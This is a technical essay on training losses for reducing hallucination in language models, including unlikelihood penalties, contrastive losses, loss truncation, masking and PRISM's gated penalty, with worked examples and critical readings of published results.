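Most of the words in a false sentence are usually harmless. Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1934, and the negative example is "The bridge opened in 1931". Only the year is wrong, but a penalty on the whole sentence lowers the probability of all five words. Deciding which tokens to penalise is a credit assignment problem.

The gradient of the unlikelihood loss makes the problem worse, because it pushes each word down by an amount equal to the word's probability. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.70, "bridge" 0.80, "opened" 0.50, "in" 0.90 and "1931" 0.10. The year then receives 0.10 of a total push of 3.00, or about 3 per cent. The word "in" receives nine times as much, although there is nothing wrong with it.

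These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) had annotators mark errors in 600 news summaries written by two language models, BART and PEGASUS. The models tended to give a lower probability to the first token of a name or number when it belonged to an invented detail. In one summary, BART named Manchester City as the opponent in a football match, which the article did not support, and gave the first token of that name a probability of 0.10. It gave 0.92 to "Wayne", the player Wayne Rooney's first name, which was correct but missing from the article.

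Including the correct sentence in the training data helps only partly. The ordinary loss raises the probability of the shared words "The bridge opened in", while the penalty lowers it. For "in", which has a probability of 0.90, the derivative with respect to the logit is −0.10 for the ordinary loss and +0.90 for the penalty, so the logit still falls. With equal weights, the combined loss −log p − log(1 − p) is lowest at p = 0.50. Training therefore tends to lower the probability of every shared word above that level, which makes the text less fluent.

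Li and colleagues' results may show a slight sign of this. When the replies followed a single sentence, the perplexity of consistent replies matched only by tags rose from 17.5 to 26.6, possibly because the penalty had spread to acceptable replies with similar wording. In full conversations, their perplexity fell slightly.

### Penalising only the altered words

The direct remedy is to leave the shared words out of the penalty. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this with MixCL, the method in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*. MixCL replaces one span (a run of neighbouring words) in a true statement with a span of the same type from a false or irrelevant statement. For example, "He was born and raised in Paris", about the footballer Thierry Henry, might become "He was born and raised in Montreal, Quebec, Canada". Words from the true statement receive the ordinary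 loss, −log p, and words from the inserted span receive −log(1 − p). Sun and colleagues call the method contrastive, but this loss is unlikelihood applied to a span.

They trained BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model, on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 conversations in which replies draw on Wikipedia. The model had to answer from memory. Three experts then used Google to fact-check 100 replies on topics from the training set and 100 on new topics.

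| | Factual, familiar topics | Factual, new topics | Human-likeness (0–2), familiar | Human-likeness (0–2), new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without MixCL | 0.76 | 0.82 | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| MixCL | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| Human replies | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.96 | 1.95 |

The 13-point gain on familiar topics is probably real. The 5-point gain on new topics is about five replies, which could easily be due to chance. The replies also became slightly more natural, so there is no sign of the damage to fluency that a sentence-wide penalty might cause.

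MixCL also continues to train the model on Wikipedia text, and the human ratings do not separate the effect of this training from that of the penalty. Sun and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect with an automatic measure, the word overlap between a reply and the Wikipedia sentence it should draw on. Removing the penalty lowered the score from 22.3 to 19.1 out of 100 on familiar topics, and from 18.0 to 16.9 on new ones. Word overlap is only a rough guide to truth. The researchers also did not compare their penalty with one covering the whole sentence, so the experiment cannot show how much the narrower target contributes.

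The credit problem partly remains when a whole span is penalised. "Quebec" follows correctly from "Montreal", as "Styria" did from "Graz", so the model probably gives "Quebec" a high probability, and the penalty pushes harder on it than on "Montreal", which introduced the error. Penalising only the first wrong token would avoid this.

Finding the wrong tokens is harder when nobody inserted them deliberately. In *BALTO* (2026), a language model checks each claim in an answer and picks out the smallest part that makes the claim wrong. In the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" receives negative feedback. *BALTO* uses reinforcement learning, which scores the trained model's own answers, rather than SFT, but an unlikelihood loss could use the same labels.

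Which tokens count as unsupported is partly a matter of convention. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test set for hallucinated claims, gives the example of the wrong price "$1,699", which a model may split into "$", "1", "," and "699". The dollar sign and the comma could appear in the correct price too, so *MUCH* labels whole claims rather than single tokens. A developer who trains on these labels still has to decide which tokens within a claim to penalise.

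### Requiring only a difference

Another remedy gives up the idea that an unsupported statement must have a low probability. A contrastive loss asks only that the model separate the supported version from the unsupported one. If the two sentences share a beginning, their log probabilities share the same terms, and these cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

log P("The bridge opened in 1934") − log P("The bridge opened in 1931") = log p("1934") − log p("1931")

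The four shared words cancel out without token-level labels. The cancellation is exact only for words before the first difference, so it helps most when the two versions are nearly identical.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train models on pairs of better and worse answers, uses a difference of this kind. Its margin m measures how much more the model favours the better answer than an earlier copy of the model did, and its loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from m whenever the better answer is factual and the worse one is hallucinated. At m = 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and the magnitude of its derivative with respect to m is 0.27. Subtracting 1 raises these to 0.69 and 0.50, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart after the push from ordinary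 DPO would have weakened. But because the loss depends only on the difference between the answers, it can fall while both become less probable.

Cao and Wang's CLIFF, the older method, compares internal representations instead of probabilities. It averages the network's final-layer outputs over a summary and passes the result through a small extra network to obtain a vector h. For two correct summaries i and j of the same article, the loss is

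−log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_j)) / Σ_k exp(sim(h_i, h_k)) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity and k runs over the other correct summaries and all the erroneous ones. The loss falls as correct summaries move closer together and erroneous ones move further away. No term directly lowers the probability of a word. To get a second correct summary, Cao and Wang translated the original into German and back.

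Cao and Wang compared the contrastive loss with unlikelihood on the same negative examples, which makes theirs the most useful experiment on the choice between the two. They trained BART and PEGASUS on two collections of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, with seven ways of making erroneous summaries. The unlikelihood loss covered every token of each erroneous summary and had the same weight as the ordinary loss. Their main measure was QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether the questions from each can be answered using the other. The contrastive loss scored higher than unlikelihood in 12 of 14 comparisons with BART and in 11 of 14 with PEGASUS.

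The table gives some of the results for BART on XSum. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording matches a human-written summary. Without negative examples, BART scored 33.09 on QuestEval and 37.14 on ROUGE-L.

| How the erroneous summaries were made | QuestEval, unlikelihood | QuestEval, contrastive | ROUGE-L, unlikelihood | ROUGE-L, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a name for another in the article | 32.90 | 33.30 | 34.96 | 35.60 |
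| Masking a name and letting BART fill the gap | 33.21 | 33.32 | 33.89 | 36.02 |
| Rewriting everything from a name onwards | 32.41 | 33.15 | 37.08 | 36.32 |
| Collecting the model's own doubtful summaries | 32.01 | 33.35 | 32.04 | 36.19 |

The last row fits the credit problem well. Cao and Wang collected summaries in which the model had given a low probability to the start of a name or number. Most of the words in such a summary are fine, and the unlikelihood loss barely affects the suspect token. With these examples, unlikelihood lost five points of ROUGE-L, while the contrastive loss achieved one of its best results. The third row does not fit, because there unlikelihood lowered the factual score and left the wording intact. Cao and Wang's own explanation is that comparing correct and erroneous summaries helps the model tell them apart.

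The differences between the methods are larger than the gains over ordinary training. The best contrastive score in the table is 0.26 points above the baseline, and QuestEval itself correlates only moderately with the share of wrong words in XSum summaries (−0.43).

Three human judges found clearer improvements when they compared summaries of 100 articles from each collection with those of the ordinarily trained BART. On XSum, they rated the unlikelihood summaries more factual in 26.3 per cent of comparisons and less factual in 11.7 per cent. For the contrastive loss, the figures were 31.3 and 7.0 per cent. The two methods were closer on CNN/DailyMail, at 17.3 and 3.0 per cent for unlikelihood and 20.0 and 2.3 per cent for the contrastive loss. The unlikelihood model had learned from gaps filled by BART and the contrastive model from doubtful summaries, so the differences between them could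 come from the loss, the examples or both. The ratings still show that a sentence-wide unlikelihood loss can reduce unsupported content, even though the automatic score for the same model barely changed.

### How much the examples matter

A penalty can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the labels. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the tokens in the model's own continuations, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 42.9 to 25.3 per cent. Penalising actual repeats instead reduced it to 13.0 per cent, so more than half of that reduction did not require knowing which tokens were repeats.

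Work on hallucination shows a similar pattern. When Sun and colleagues replaced their carefully chosen false statements with random ones, the overlap score on familiar topics was 20.8, about halfway between the 19.1 without a penalty and the 22.3 with the full method. Cao and Wang tried using summaries of unrelated articles as the erroneous examples. On CNN/DailyMail, judges preferred the resulting model over the ordinary one about as often as they preferred a model trained on doubtful summaries over the ordinary one. On XSum, where invented details are more common, the doubtful summaries worked better.

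Any test of a grounding penalty therefore needs a control in which the same number of negative examples are chosen at random. Without one, a developer may credit an expensive fact-checking step with an improvement that random examples would also have produced.

Among targeted examples, a model seems to learn most from its own mistakes. Sun and colleagues' overlap score dropped by about half a point when they removed false statements generated by the model and kept those found by a search. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) reports a more direct test on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It induces unfaithful answers by masking 100 of a model's retrieval heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from the prompt. Each model improved more when trained on errors induced in itself than on errors induced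 in the other. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss suggests that the same should hold for penalties. The tokens of a false statement that the model would never make already have low probabilities, so penalising them has little effect.

### Evidence from recent models

BART and PEGASUS are far smaller than current language models and were built to be fine-tuned for one task at a time. They also made many mistakes, and 58.7 per cent of BART's summaries in the XSum part of Cao and Wang's sample contained at least one invented detail. Current models invent less in short summaries, so a penalty that helped BART may have less to correct in them.

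No known test published in 2025 or 2026 applies the unlikelihood loss to unsupported facts in a large, recent model. The closest is a proposal in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), which studies how an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, responds to expressions of certainty and doubt. The paper suggests finding false statements that a model makes with high confidence, such as those that confuse closely related people or places, and penalising them with unlikelihood. The loss suits this purpose because its penalty is largest where the model is most confident. No one has tested whether it would teach a large model to be careful in general or only to avoid the listed statements. Recent work such as *BALTO* and the modified form of DPO pursues the same aim with reinforcement learning or preference pairs, so success there would not show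 that adding a penalty to SFT works.

Similar penalties exist for models that describe images and videos, with the image or video as the reference. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) defines an object hallucination as a noun for something absent from the video, and an action hallucination as a verb for something that does not happen in it. It builds false captions as negative examples for a contrastive loss. Many such errors come from learned language patterns. *PostAlign* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 500 images, 89.2 per cent of the hallucinated tokens still appeared when the image was removed. *Grounded Visual Factualization* (Morbiato, Romano and Persona, 2025) proposes adding to the loss a weighted count of contradictions between the answer and known facts about the image, such as the number of apples.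 As written, this penalty could not train a model, because a count of errors in finished text changes in discrete steps and provides no usable gradient. The paper also describes its experimental results as "fabricated", so it provides no evidence that the method works.

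## Penalising confidence in doubtful training answers

A penalty on negative examples requires statements that the model should not make, but many developers have only ordinary training answers, some of which are doubtful. Suppose the only training answer about Anna Huber, the invented engineer, gives Graz as her birthplace, and an automatic check finds no support for that. Without a corrected version to train on, the developer can drop the answer, keep it but leave "Graz" out of the loss, or train on all of it and penalise the model for becoming too sure of "Graz".

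The table compares how each choice directly pushes the logit of "Graz" when the model gives that token a probability of 0.60. A negative derivative raises the logit.

| Treatment | Derivative for "Graz" | Does the model learn from the rest of the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | −0.40 | Yes |
| Dropping the answer | 0 | No |
| Leaving "Graz" out of the loss | 0 | Yes |
| Ordinary SFT plus an unlikelihood penalty with weight λ | −0.40 + 0.60λ | Yes |

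The penalty lowers the logit only if λ is above 0.67.

### Dropping answers with a high loss

Loss truncation treats a high training loss as a sign that something is wrong with the answer, so it needs no fact-checker. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) compared 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection of news articles, with the text from which a model would have to write each one. They found that 35 per cent of the headlines contained facts that were not in the text. One headline about a Microsoft upgrade, for example, mentioned Thursday, although the text gave no day. A model has little chance of predicting such details, so the headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80 per cent contained new facts.

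Training starts normally on all the data, because early losses reveal little about the quality of an answer. The training program then keeps a record of recent losses and finds the cutoff that separates the highest fraction c from the rest. From that point on, each example contributes

loss = −log P(answer | prompt) if this value is below the cutoff, and 0 otherwise

Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 for the headlines, so training dropped the 60 per cent with the highest losses. Since only about 35 per cent of headlines contained new facts, at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines were fully supported. The model had already trained on them in the normal phase, so it still learned something from them.

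The method also has a mathematical justification. Kang and Hashimoto wanted a model whose writing even an ideal classifier could not tell from human writing. Let D be the total variation distance between the two kinds of writing, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it is always right. They proved that

D² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the distribution of the retained data. Without truncation, a single training answer to which the model gives zero probability makes KL infinite. Dropping that answer makes the bound finite again. But at c = 0.6 the last two terms already add up to 1.56, and D² can never exceed 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at the setting used for the headlines, and becomes informative only when c is below about 0.41.

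Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, against 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for the ordinarily trained model using beam search, a standard way of finding a probable sentence. However, the truncated model also used rejection sampling, which means it generated many headlines and kept one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto did not measure factual accuracy with truncation alone, so the improvement could come from either step. Truncation alone raised a general quality score, also based on human judgements, from 0.58 to 0.70.

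In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested loss truncation by itself on five collections of summaries and simplified texts. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was not in the source text. The model was BART, and each result comes from one run.

| Data | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation based on names and numbers only |
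|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical summaries) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Truncation reduced hallucination on all five datasets, but the rate was still 42.7 per cent on Cochrane and above 58 per cent on both sets of news summaries. Flores and Cohan found that this was because loss did not reliably separate supported from unsupported examples. The two groups had almost the same average loss before fine-tuning. After one pass through the data, unsupported examples had a higher average, but the groups still overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. Most tokens in an answer are ordinary words, so a wrong date has little effect on the answer's average loss. The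 credit problem therefore affects the detection of unsupported statements as well as the penalty.

The last column shows what happened when Flores and Cohan chose the examples to drop by their loss on names, numbers and similar items alone. On Cochrane, unsupported items had an average loss of 1.59 after one pass, against 0.33 for supported ones, and the hallucination rate halved. The summaries also shared much less wording with the human-written ones, with an overlap score of 21.8 instead of 37.6, so the model may have changed what it wrote about as well as how accurately it wrote. On XSum, loss was a misleading signal because unsupported items were easier to predict, with a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35).

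Unsupported training sentences can also be found without using the loss, by checking their names and numbers against the source. When Flores and Cohan deleted every training sentence that contained an unsupported name or number, the hallucination rate on CNN/DailyMail fell to 32.0 per cent. Part of that improvement comes from using the same check to select the sentences and measure the outcome. On the other four datasets, deletion did either a little better or slightly worse than loss truncation.

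### Leaving doubtful tokens out of the loss

Once a developer has labels for individual statements, dropping whole answers is wasteful. Loss masking removes only the doubtful tokens:

masked loss = −Σ_t (1 − m_t) × log p_t

where m_t is 1 for a doubtful token and 0 for any other. The masked words stay in the text, so the model still reads "born in Graz" when it learns to predict the next sentence. Becker and colleagues go further and rewrite training answers to remove the claims that the base model cannot recall.

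Masking works well when fine-tuning itself would create the fault. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) studied programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. A common way to train them is to let a model solve tasks with written guidance in its prompt, then fine-tune it on its successful solutions with the guidance removed. The solutions still contain phrases such as "according to the task guidance", even though the new prompt has no such guidance. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models referred to the absent guidance in 12.2 to 46.0 per cent of test runs, compared with at most 2.2 per cent when the guidance had stayed in the training prompts.

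Liu and colleagues found the sentences to mask by comparing the probabilities of each token with and without the guidance:

Δ_t = log p(token | prompt with guidance) − log p(token | prompt without it)

Δ should be large for sentences that refer to the guidance, but also for sensible plans that the model took from it, and the developer wants to keep those plans in the training data. A small classifier therefore combined Δ with the model's internal representation of each sentence to separate references from plans. Masking the selected sentences reduced references by 72.5 to 94.6 per cent without harming task success. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the reference rate on the shopping task fell from 46.0 to 3.4 per cent.

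Reducing the weight of these sentences instead of masking them left more references to missing guidance. This is relevant to grounding penalties because an ordinary loss with a weak penalty still pushes up the probability of doubtful answers, though less strongly. However, Liu and colleagues counted only these references, not false statements about the world, so their figures cannot show that masking makes answers more accurate.

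The effect on accuracy is clearer in *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026), which taught models to check their own answers to trivia questions. In each training sequence, the model answers the question, answers a related checking question written by a larger model, and then answers the original question again. A verdict states whether its two answers to the original question agree. The reply to the user gives the answer if they agree and declines if they don't. SFT trains the model to produce the whole sequence itself, but some sequences contain false answers, which the model might learn to repeat.

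Altinisik and colleagues compared three ways of handling false answers in the training data. With no masking, every part counts towards the loss. Minimal masking skips only the false answers, while span masking skips everything up to and including the last false answer. If both answers to the original question are false, minimal masking still trains the model on the checking question, but span masking trains it only on the verdict and the final reply. The researchers judged the answers to the original question against known correct answers, and had two other language models judge the answers to the checking questions.

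They fine-tuned eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the average of their results on TriviaQA, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66.9% | 29.7% | 3.4% |
| No masking | 59.4% | 10.2% | 30.4% |
| Minimal masking | 62.7% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Span masking | 63.0% | 12.4% | 24.6% |

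Teaching the models to check themselves, with or without masking, produced almost all of the drop in wrong answers. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the weaker results without masking to the reinforcement of false content, but the unmasked version gave the fewest wrong answers in five of the eight models, which does not fit that explanation well. Masking more reliably made the models decline fewer questions. With minimal masking, they answered about five more questions in every hundred and got roughly 65 per cent of those right, compared with 85 per cent of the questions they answered without masking.

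The difference may be small because the false answers came from the models themselves. Each model already gave its own mistakes a fairly high probability, so training on them had less to change than training on unfamiliar claims would.

Masking withholds the reward for a doubtful statement but doesn't lower the statement's existing probability. This was enough in the shopping task, because the model had referred to missing guidance in only 0.6 per cent of runs before fine-tuning. The trivia models, by contrast, gave wrong answers to almost 30 per cent of questions from the start. To reduce an existing tendency, the training signal has to discourage it.

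### How PRISM adds a penalty

*PRISM*, a method by Xu, Zheng and Song, applies such a penalty to the training answers themselves. It starts with a public set of chat prompts and answers written by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. An automatic process splits each answer into chunks of up to 200 tokens, extracts the atomic facts and records which facts rely on an earlier chunk or on the user's prompt. The training set has 265,568 answers with about 12 facts each, and 867,202 links between facts and the material they rely on.

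Each sentence receives a risk score between 0 and 1. As in the example of Huber's Styrian birth, a sentence takes on the higher risk of any sentence it directly relies on. The score then becomes a support weight for the words that express the fact:

w = 1 − risk

A sentence with a risk of 0.4 therefore has a support weight of 0.6. Words outside the fact spans, such as "Anna Huber was", receive only the ordinary loss, so the method avoids much of the credit problem of whole-sentence penalties.

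Two conditions, called gates, determine whether the penalty applies to a token in a fact span. The preference gate opens only if the target, the token in the training answer, is the model's most probable choice at that position. If the model assigns another token a higher probability, it is not overconfident in the target, so the penalty has nothing to correct.

The consistency gate tests a planned change that multiplies the target's probability p by w and shares the removed probability among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The gate opens only if the target would still rank first afterwards. Without this condition, the penalty could make another token the most probable while the ordinary loss kept training the model towards the target.

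When both gates are open, the token receives the unlikelihood loss. The total is

total loss = mean over all answer tokens of [−log p_t] + λ × mean over fact tokens of [α_t × −log(1 − p_t)]

where p_t is the probability of the target at position t and α_t is zero whenever either gate is closed. Because the two means cover different numbers of tokens, the strength of the penalty on one token depends on how common fact tokens are as well as on λ. The ordinary loss continues to apply to every answer token, including the doubtful ones.

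### What the consistency gate lets through

In the earlier case, the model gives Graz a probability of 0.60, Vienna 0.20, and Linz and Salzburg 0.10 each. A small change in the risk score determines whether the penalty applies.

| City | Now | Planned, risk 0.4 | Planned, risk 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz (target) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Vienna | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Linz | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.175 |
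| Salzburg | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| Consistency gate | | Open | Closed |

At a risk of 0.4, Graz would keep its lead over Vienna, so the penalty applies. At 0.5, Vienna would overtake it, so the gate turns the penalty off and Graz receives only the ordinary loss, even though the claim is more doubtful.

A general condition follows from the definition of the gate, although it is a derivation from the method and not a result in *PRISM*. Let c now stand for the strongest rival's share of all the probability that is not on the target. Vienna has 0.20 of the remaining 0.40, so its share is 0.5. After the planned change the target has p·w and the rival has c(1 − p·w). The target stays first if

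p·w ≥ c(1 − p·w), which gives p·w ≥ c / (1 + c)

When p is 0.9 and c is 0.5, w must be at least 0.37, so the penalty applies only if the risk is 0.63 or lower. At a risk of 1, w is zero and the penalty never applies, however confident the model is. The next table gives the lowest target probability at which the penalty applies.

| Risk | Strongest rival has 10% of the rest | Strongest rival has 50% of the rest | Strongest rival has 90% of the rest |
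|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | Never | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | Never | Never |
| 1.0 | Never | Never | Never |

The penalty applies to doubtful claims most easily when there are many alternatives, each with a low probability. For a birth year, the rest of the probability may be spread over dozens of years, so the gate can open even at a high risk. When a question has only two plausible answers, most of the remaining probability falls on one alternative, so the gate stays closed even at a much lower risk.

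These thresholds also limit how far the penalty can lower a probability, because the gate uses the model's current probabilities at each step. With a risk of 0.4 and a rival share that stays at 0.5, the gate closes once the probability of Graz falls below 0.56, so the penalty cannot lower it to the planned 0.36. After the gate closes, only the ordinary loss acts on Graz, and it raises the probability again. The gate closes at a higher probability for riskier claims, so the model stays more confident in them even though they warrant less confidence.

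How much this matters depends on the risk scores. The penalty can act on many unsupported sentences if the checker gives most of them a moderate score. But if the checker gives a score of 1 to everything it cannot confirm, the penalty has no effect on those sentences, and the model learns them as it would in ordinary SFT. A developer could prevent this by masking any fact token whose risk is too high for the gate to open.

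### Greedy decoding

Both gates are designed to keep the target ranked first. Under greedy decoding, a model that answered "Graz" before the penalty should still answer "Graz" afterwards, given the same prompt and preceding words. Only the target's margin over the alternatives changes at the penalised position. This change becomes visible when a program samples answers with some randomness or uses the probabilities to measure confidence.

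The gates do not control the penalty's effect on other prompts. Because the same parameters produce every answer, a model that has learned smaller margins on doubtful facts may also have smaller margins on new questions. If two cities had almost equal probabilities, their order could change and greedy decoding would give a different answer. Nothing in the penalty makes that answer more likely to be true. The penalty can improve greedy answers only through indirect effects like this, and only experiments can show whether it does.

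### Factual results

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with ordinary SFT and, separately, with *PRISM*, for one pass through the data each. They measured factual performance in three ways. HHEM, the classifier described earlier, scored how well generated text agreed with a reference text. PopQA and TriviaQA tested short answers to factual questions, and the model could read five passages retrieved by a search program for each question.

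| Model | Training | HHEM | PopQA | TriviaQA | Factual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 94.53 | 58.54 | 68.95 | 74.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | *PRISM* | 95.03 | 59.54 | 68.90 | 74.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 94.83 | 54.90 | 69.22 | 72.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | *PRISM* | 95.13 | 60.83 | 71.22 | 75.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 88.12 | 58.18 | 68.10 | 71.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *PRISM* | 89.76 | 59.75 | 69.23 | 72.91 |

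The factual average rose by 0.48, 2.75 and 1.44 points. Eight of the nine scores improved, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the paper reports only one score for each combination, with no repeated runs or error bars. A score of 59 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of this noise, but randomness in training adds more.

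The gain on Qwen3-4B is the smallest and the least reliable, because two of the three other penalty weights that Xu and colleagues tried gave a factual average below that of ordinary SFT. They suggest that this model had little room to improve, since its HHEM score was already close to 95. That may be true of HHEM, but it cannot explain the lack of progress on TriviaQA, where the score was 69.

*PRISM* produced its largest gain with Qwen3-8B, whose factual average was 2.75 points higher than with ordinary SFT. About 70 per cent of that gain comes from one test, PopQA, where the model scored 60.83 with *PRISM* and 54.90 with ordinary SFT. The ordinary SFT score looks unusually low, because the smaller Qwen model reached 58.54 with the same training. If Qwen3-8B had matched that score, the gain in its average would have been 1.5 points. A second run of ordinary SFT would show whether the low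 score was due to chance.

Llama-3.1-8B improved most consistently, gaining 1.1 to 1.6 points on all three tests. Its scores on general skills were mixed.

The choice of tests also limits what can be concluded from the gains. The PopQA and TriviaQA prompts include five relevant passages, so these tests mainly measure whether a model can find the answer in the text it is given. HHEM likewise compares an answer with a given text. None of the three measures how often the model invents an answer when it has no documents and does not know the fact, the situation in which the experiments on unfamiliar training data gave the strongest reason to expect a benefit.

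### Does the penalty add anything to a mask?

Xu and colleagues removed one component of the method at a time on Qwen3-4B to find out which ones matter. One version kept the fact-based mask but dropped the model-aware reallocation, which responds to the model's current preferences. The other applied the model-aware updates without using the mask to confine them.

| Version | HHEM | PopQA | TriviaQA | Factual average |
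|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.53 | 58.54 | 68.95 | 74.01 |
| Full *PRISM* | 95.03 | 59.54 | 68.90 | 74.49 |
| Without model-aware reallocation | 94.83 | 58.54 | 68.14 | 73.84 |
| Without the knowledge mask | 94.04 | 59.97 | 68.97 | 74.33 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two components complement each other, but the factual scores are weak evidence for the mask. Removing it lowered the average by 0.16 points, yet the model did slightly better on both sets of questions without it. Among the factual scores, the mask improved only HHEM, though it helped general-skill scores more clearly. Removing the reallocation lowered the average by 0.65 points, to just below ordinary SFT. This drop is larger, but all four averages lie within 0.65 points of each other, and each comes from a single run.

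The most useful comparison would have been with a plain masking baseline. Xu and colleagues describe one that excludes every fact span with a factuality score below 1 from the ordinary loss and adds no penalty, but their main results include only ordinary SFT, *PRISM*, SEAL and NOVA. The version without reallocation is the nearest substitute. It may not be equivalent, because the baseline uses the mask to remove doubtful words from the ordinary loss, while the discussion of the components says the mask selects where the correction applies. The component test also used the model on which *PRISM* gained least, so it doesn't show whether masking alone would have produced the larger gains on Qwen3-8B and Llama.

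## Where the removed probability goes

Masking leaves the probability of a doubtful statement alone, while a penalty takes some of it away. Whether answers become more accurate depends on where that probability goes. The argument for a grounding penalty runs as follows:

1. After SFT, the model gives an unsupported answer a high probability.
2. The penalty lowers that probability.
3. The freed probability goes to something better, such as the true answer or an admission that the model does not know.
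4. The model therefore hallucinates less.

The experiments on unfamiliar facts support the first premise, and the second holds whenever the penalty outweighs the ordinary loss on the same token. The third is less certain because the unlikelihood loss specifies only which token to avoid.

### Replacing one false answer with another

Suppose a person was born in Salzburg, but the model gives Graz a probability of 0.60, Vienna 0.20, and Linz and Salzburg 0.10 each. A fact-checker flags Graz as false, and training applies the unlikelihood loss to it. After one step of size 1, taken directly on the logits, Graz falls to 0.40, Vienna rises to 0.32, and Linz and Salzburg rise to 0.14 each. Of the 0.20 that Graz lost, 0.16 went to the two other false answers and only 0.04 to the true one. The probability that a randomly sampled answer is wrong therefore falls from 90 to 86 per cent.

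After a second step, Vienna is the most probable answer, at 0.41, so greedy decoding now gives a different false birthplace. The consistency gate in *PRISM* would stop the penalty before Vienna overtook Graz, but greedy decoding would then still give Graz, which is also false.

The penalty raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. The softmax turns a larger rise in a logit into a larger percentage gain in probability, so the strongest alternative gets more than a proportional share of the removed probability. In the first step, Vienna's share of the probability not assigned to Graz grows from 50 to 54 per cent.

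The same two steps would have corrected the answer if the person had been born in Vienna. A penalty can therefore make greedy decoding produce the correct answer when that answer is already the model's second most probable. This ranking is plausible for a fact the model has partly learned, but much less so for one that never appeared in its pre-training text.

### The squeezing effect

The outcome can be worse when the penalised answer was already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely answer concentrates probability on the answer the model already gives the highest probability. They analyse updates that reverse the ordinary loss for an unwanted answer, as DPO does for the worse answer in each pair.

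Suppose training lowers the probability of Linz, a false answer that starts at only 0.10. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 with the reversed SFT loss and of the same step with the unlikelihood loss.

| City | Before | Reversed SFT loss on Linz | Unlikelihood loss on Linz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz (false, current favourite) | 0.600 | 0.734 | 0.618 |
| Vienna (false) | 0.200 | 0.164 | 0.197 |
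| Linz (false, penalised) | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.087 |
| Salzburg (true) | 0.100 | 0.074 | 0.097 |

With the reversed loss, the probability of Graz rises by 0.134, although that of Linz falls by only 0.073. The rest of the increase comes from Vienna and from Salzburg, the true answer. The step raises the logit of Graz by 0.60 and that of Salzburg by only 0.10, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of Salzburg falls.

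For a simple softmax classifier, Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalised answer always loses probability and that the most likely of the other answers always gains some. They also report that the effect tends to grow when the model already concentrates its probability on a few answers, as pre-trained models usually do, and when the penalised answer is less likely.

Here the unlikelihood loss lowers the logit of Linz by only 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the reversed loss. Squeezing is therefore a greater danger for DPO and similar methods than for a grounding penalty based on unlikelihood, though both shift probability in the same direction.

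Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in six small models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples at a time from two public collections of better and worse answers, and tracked the log probabilities of many responses during DPO. The worse answers became less likely, as intended, but so did the better answers and all the other responses they tracked, including paraphrases of both. To find where the probability went, they fed the model each better answer token by token and recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ordinary SFT had raised the log probability of the better answers more slowly, from −130 to −90.

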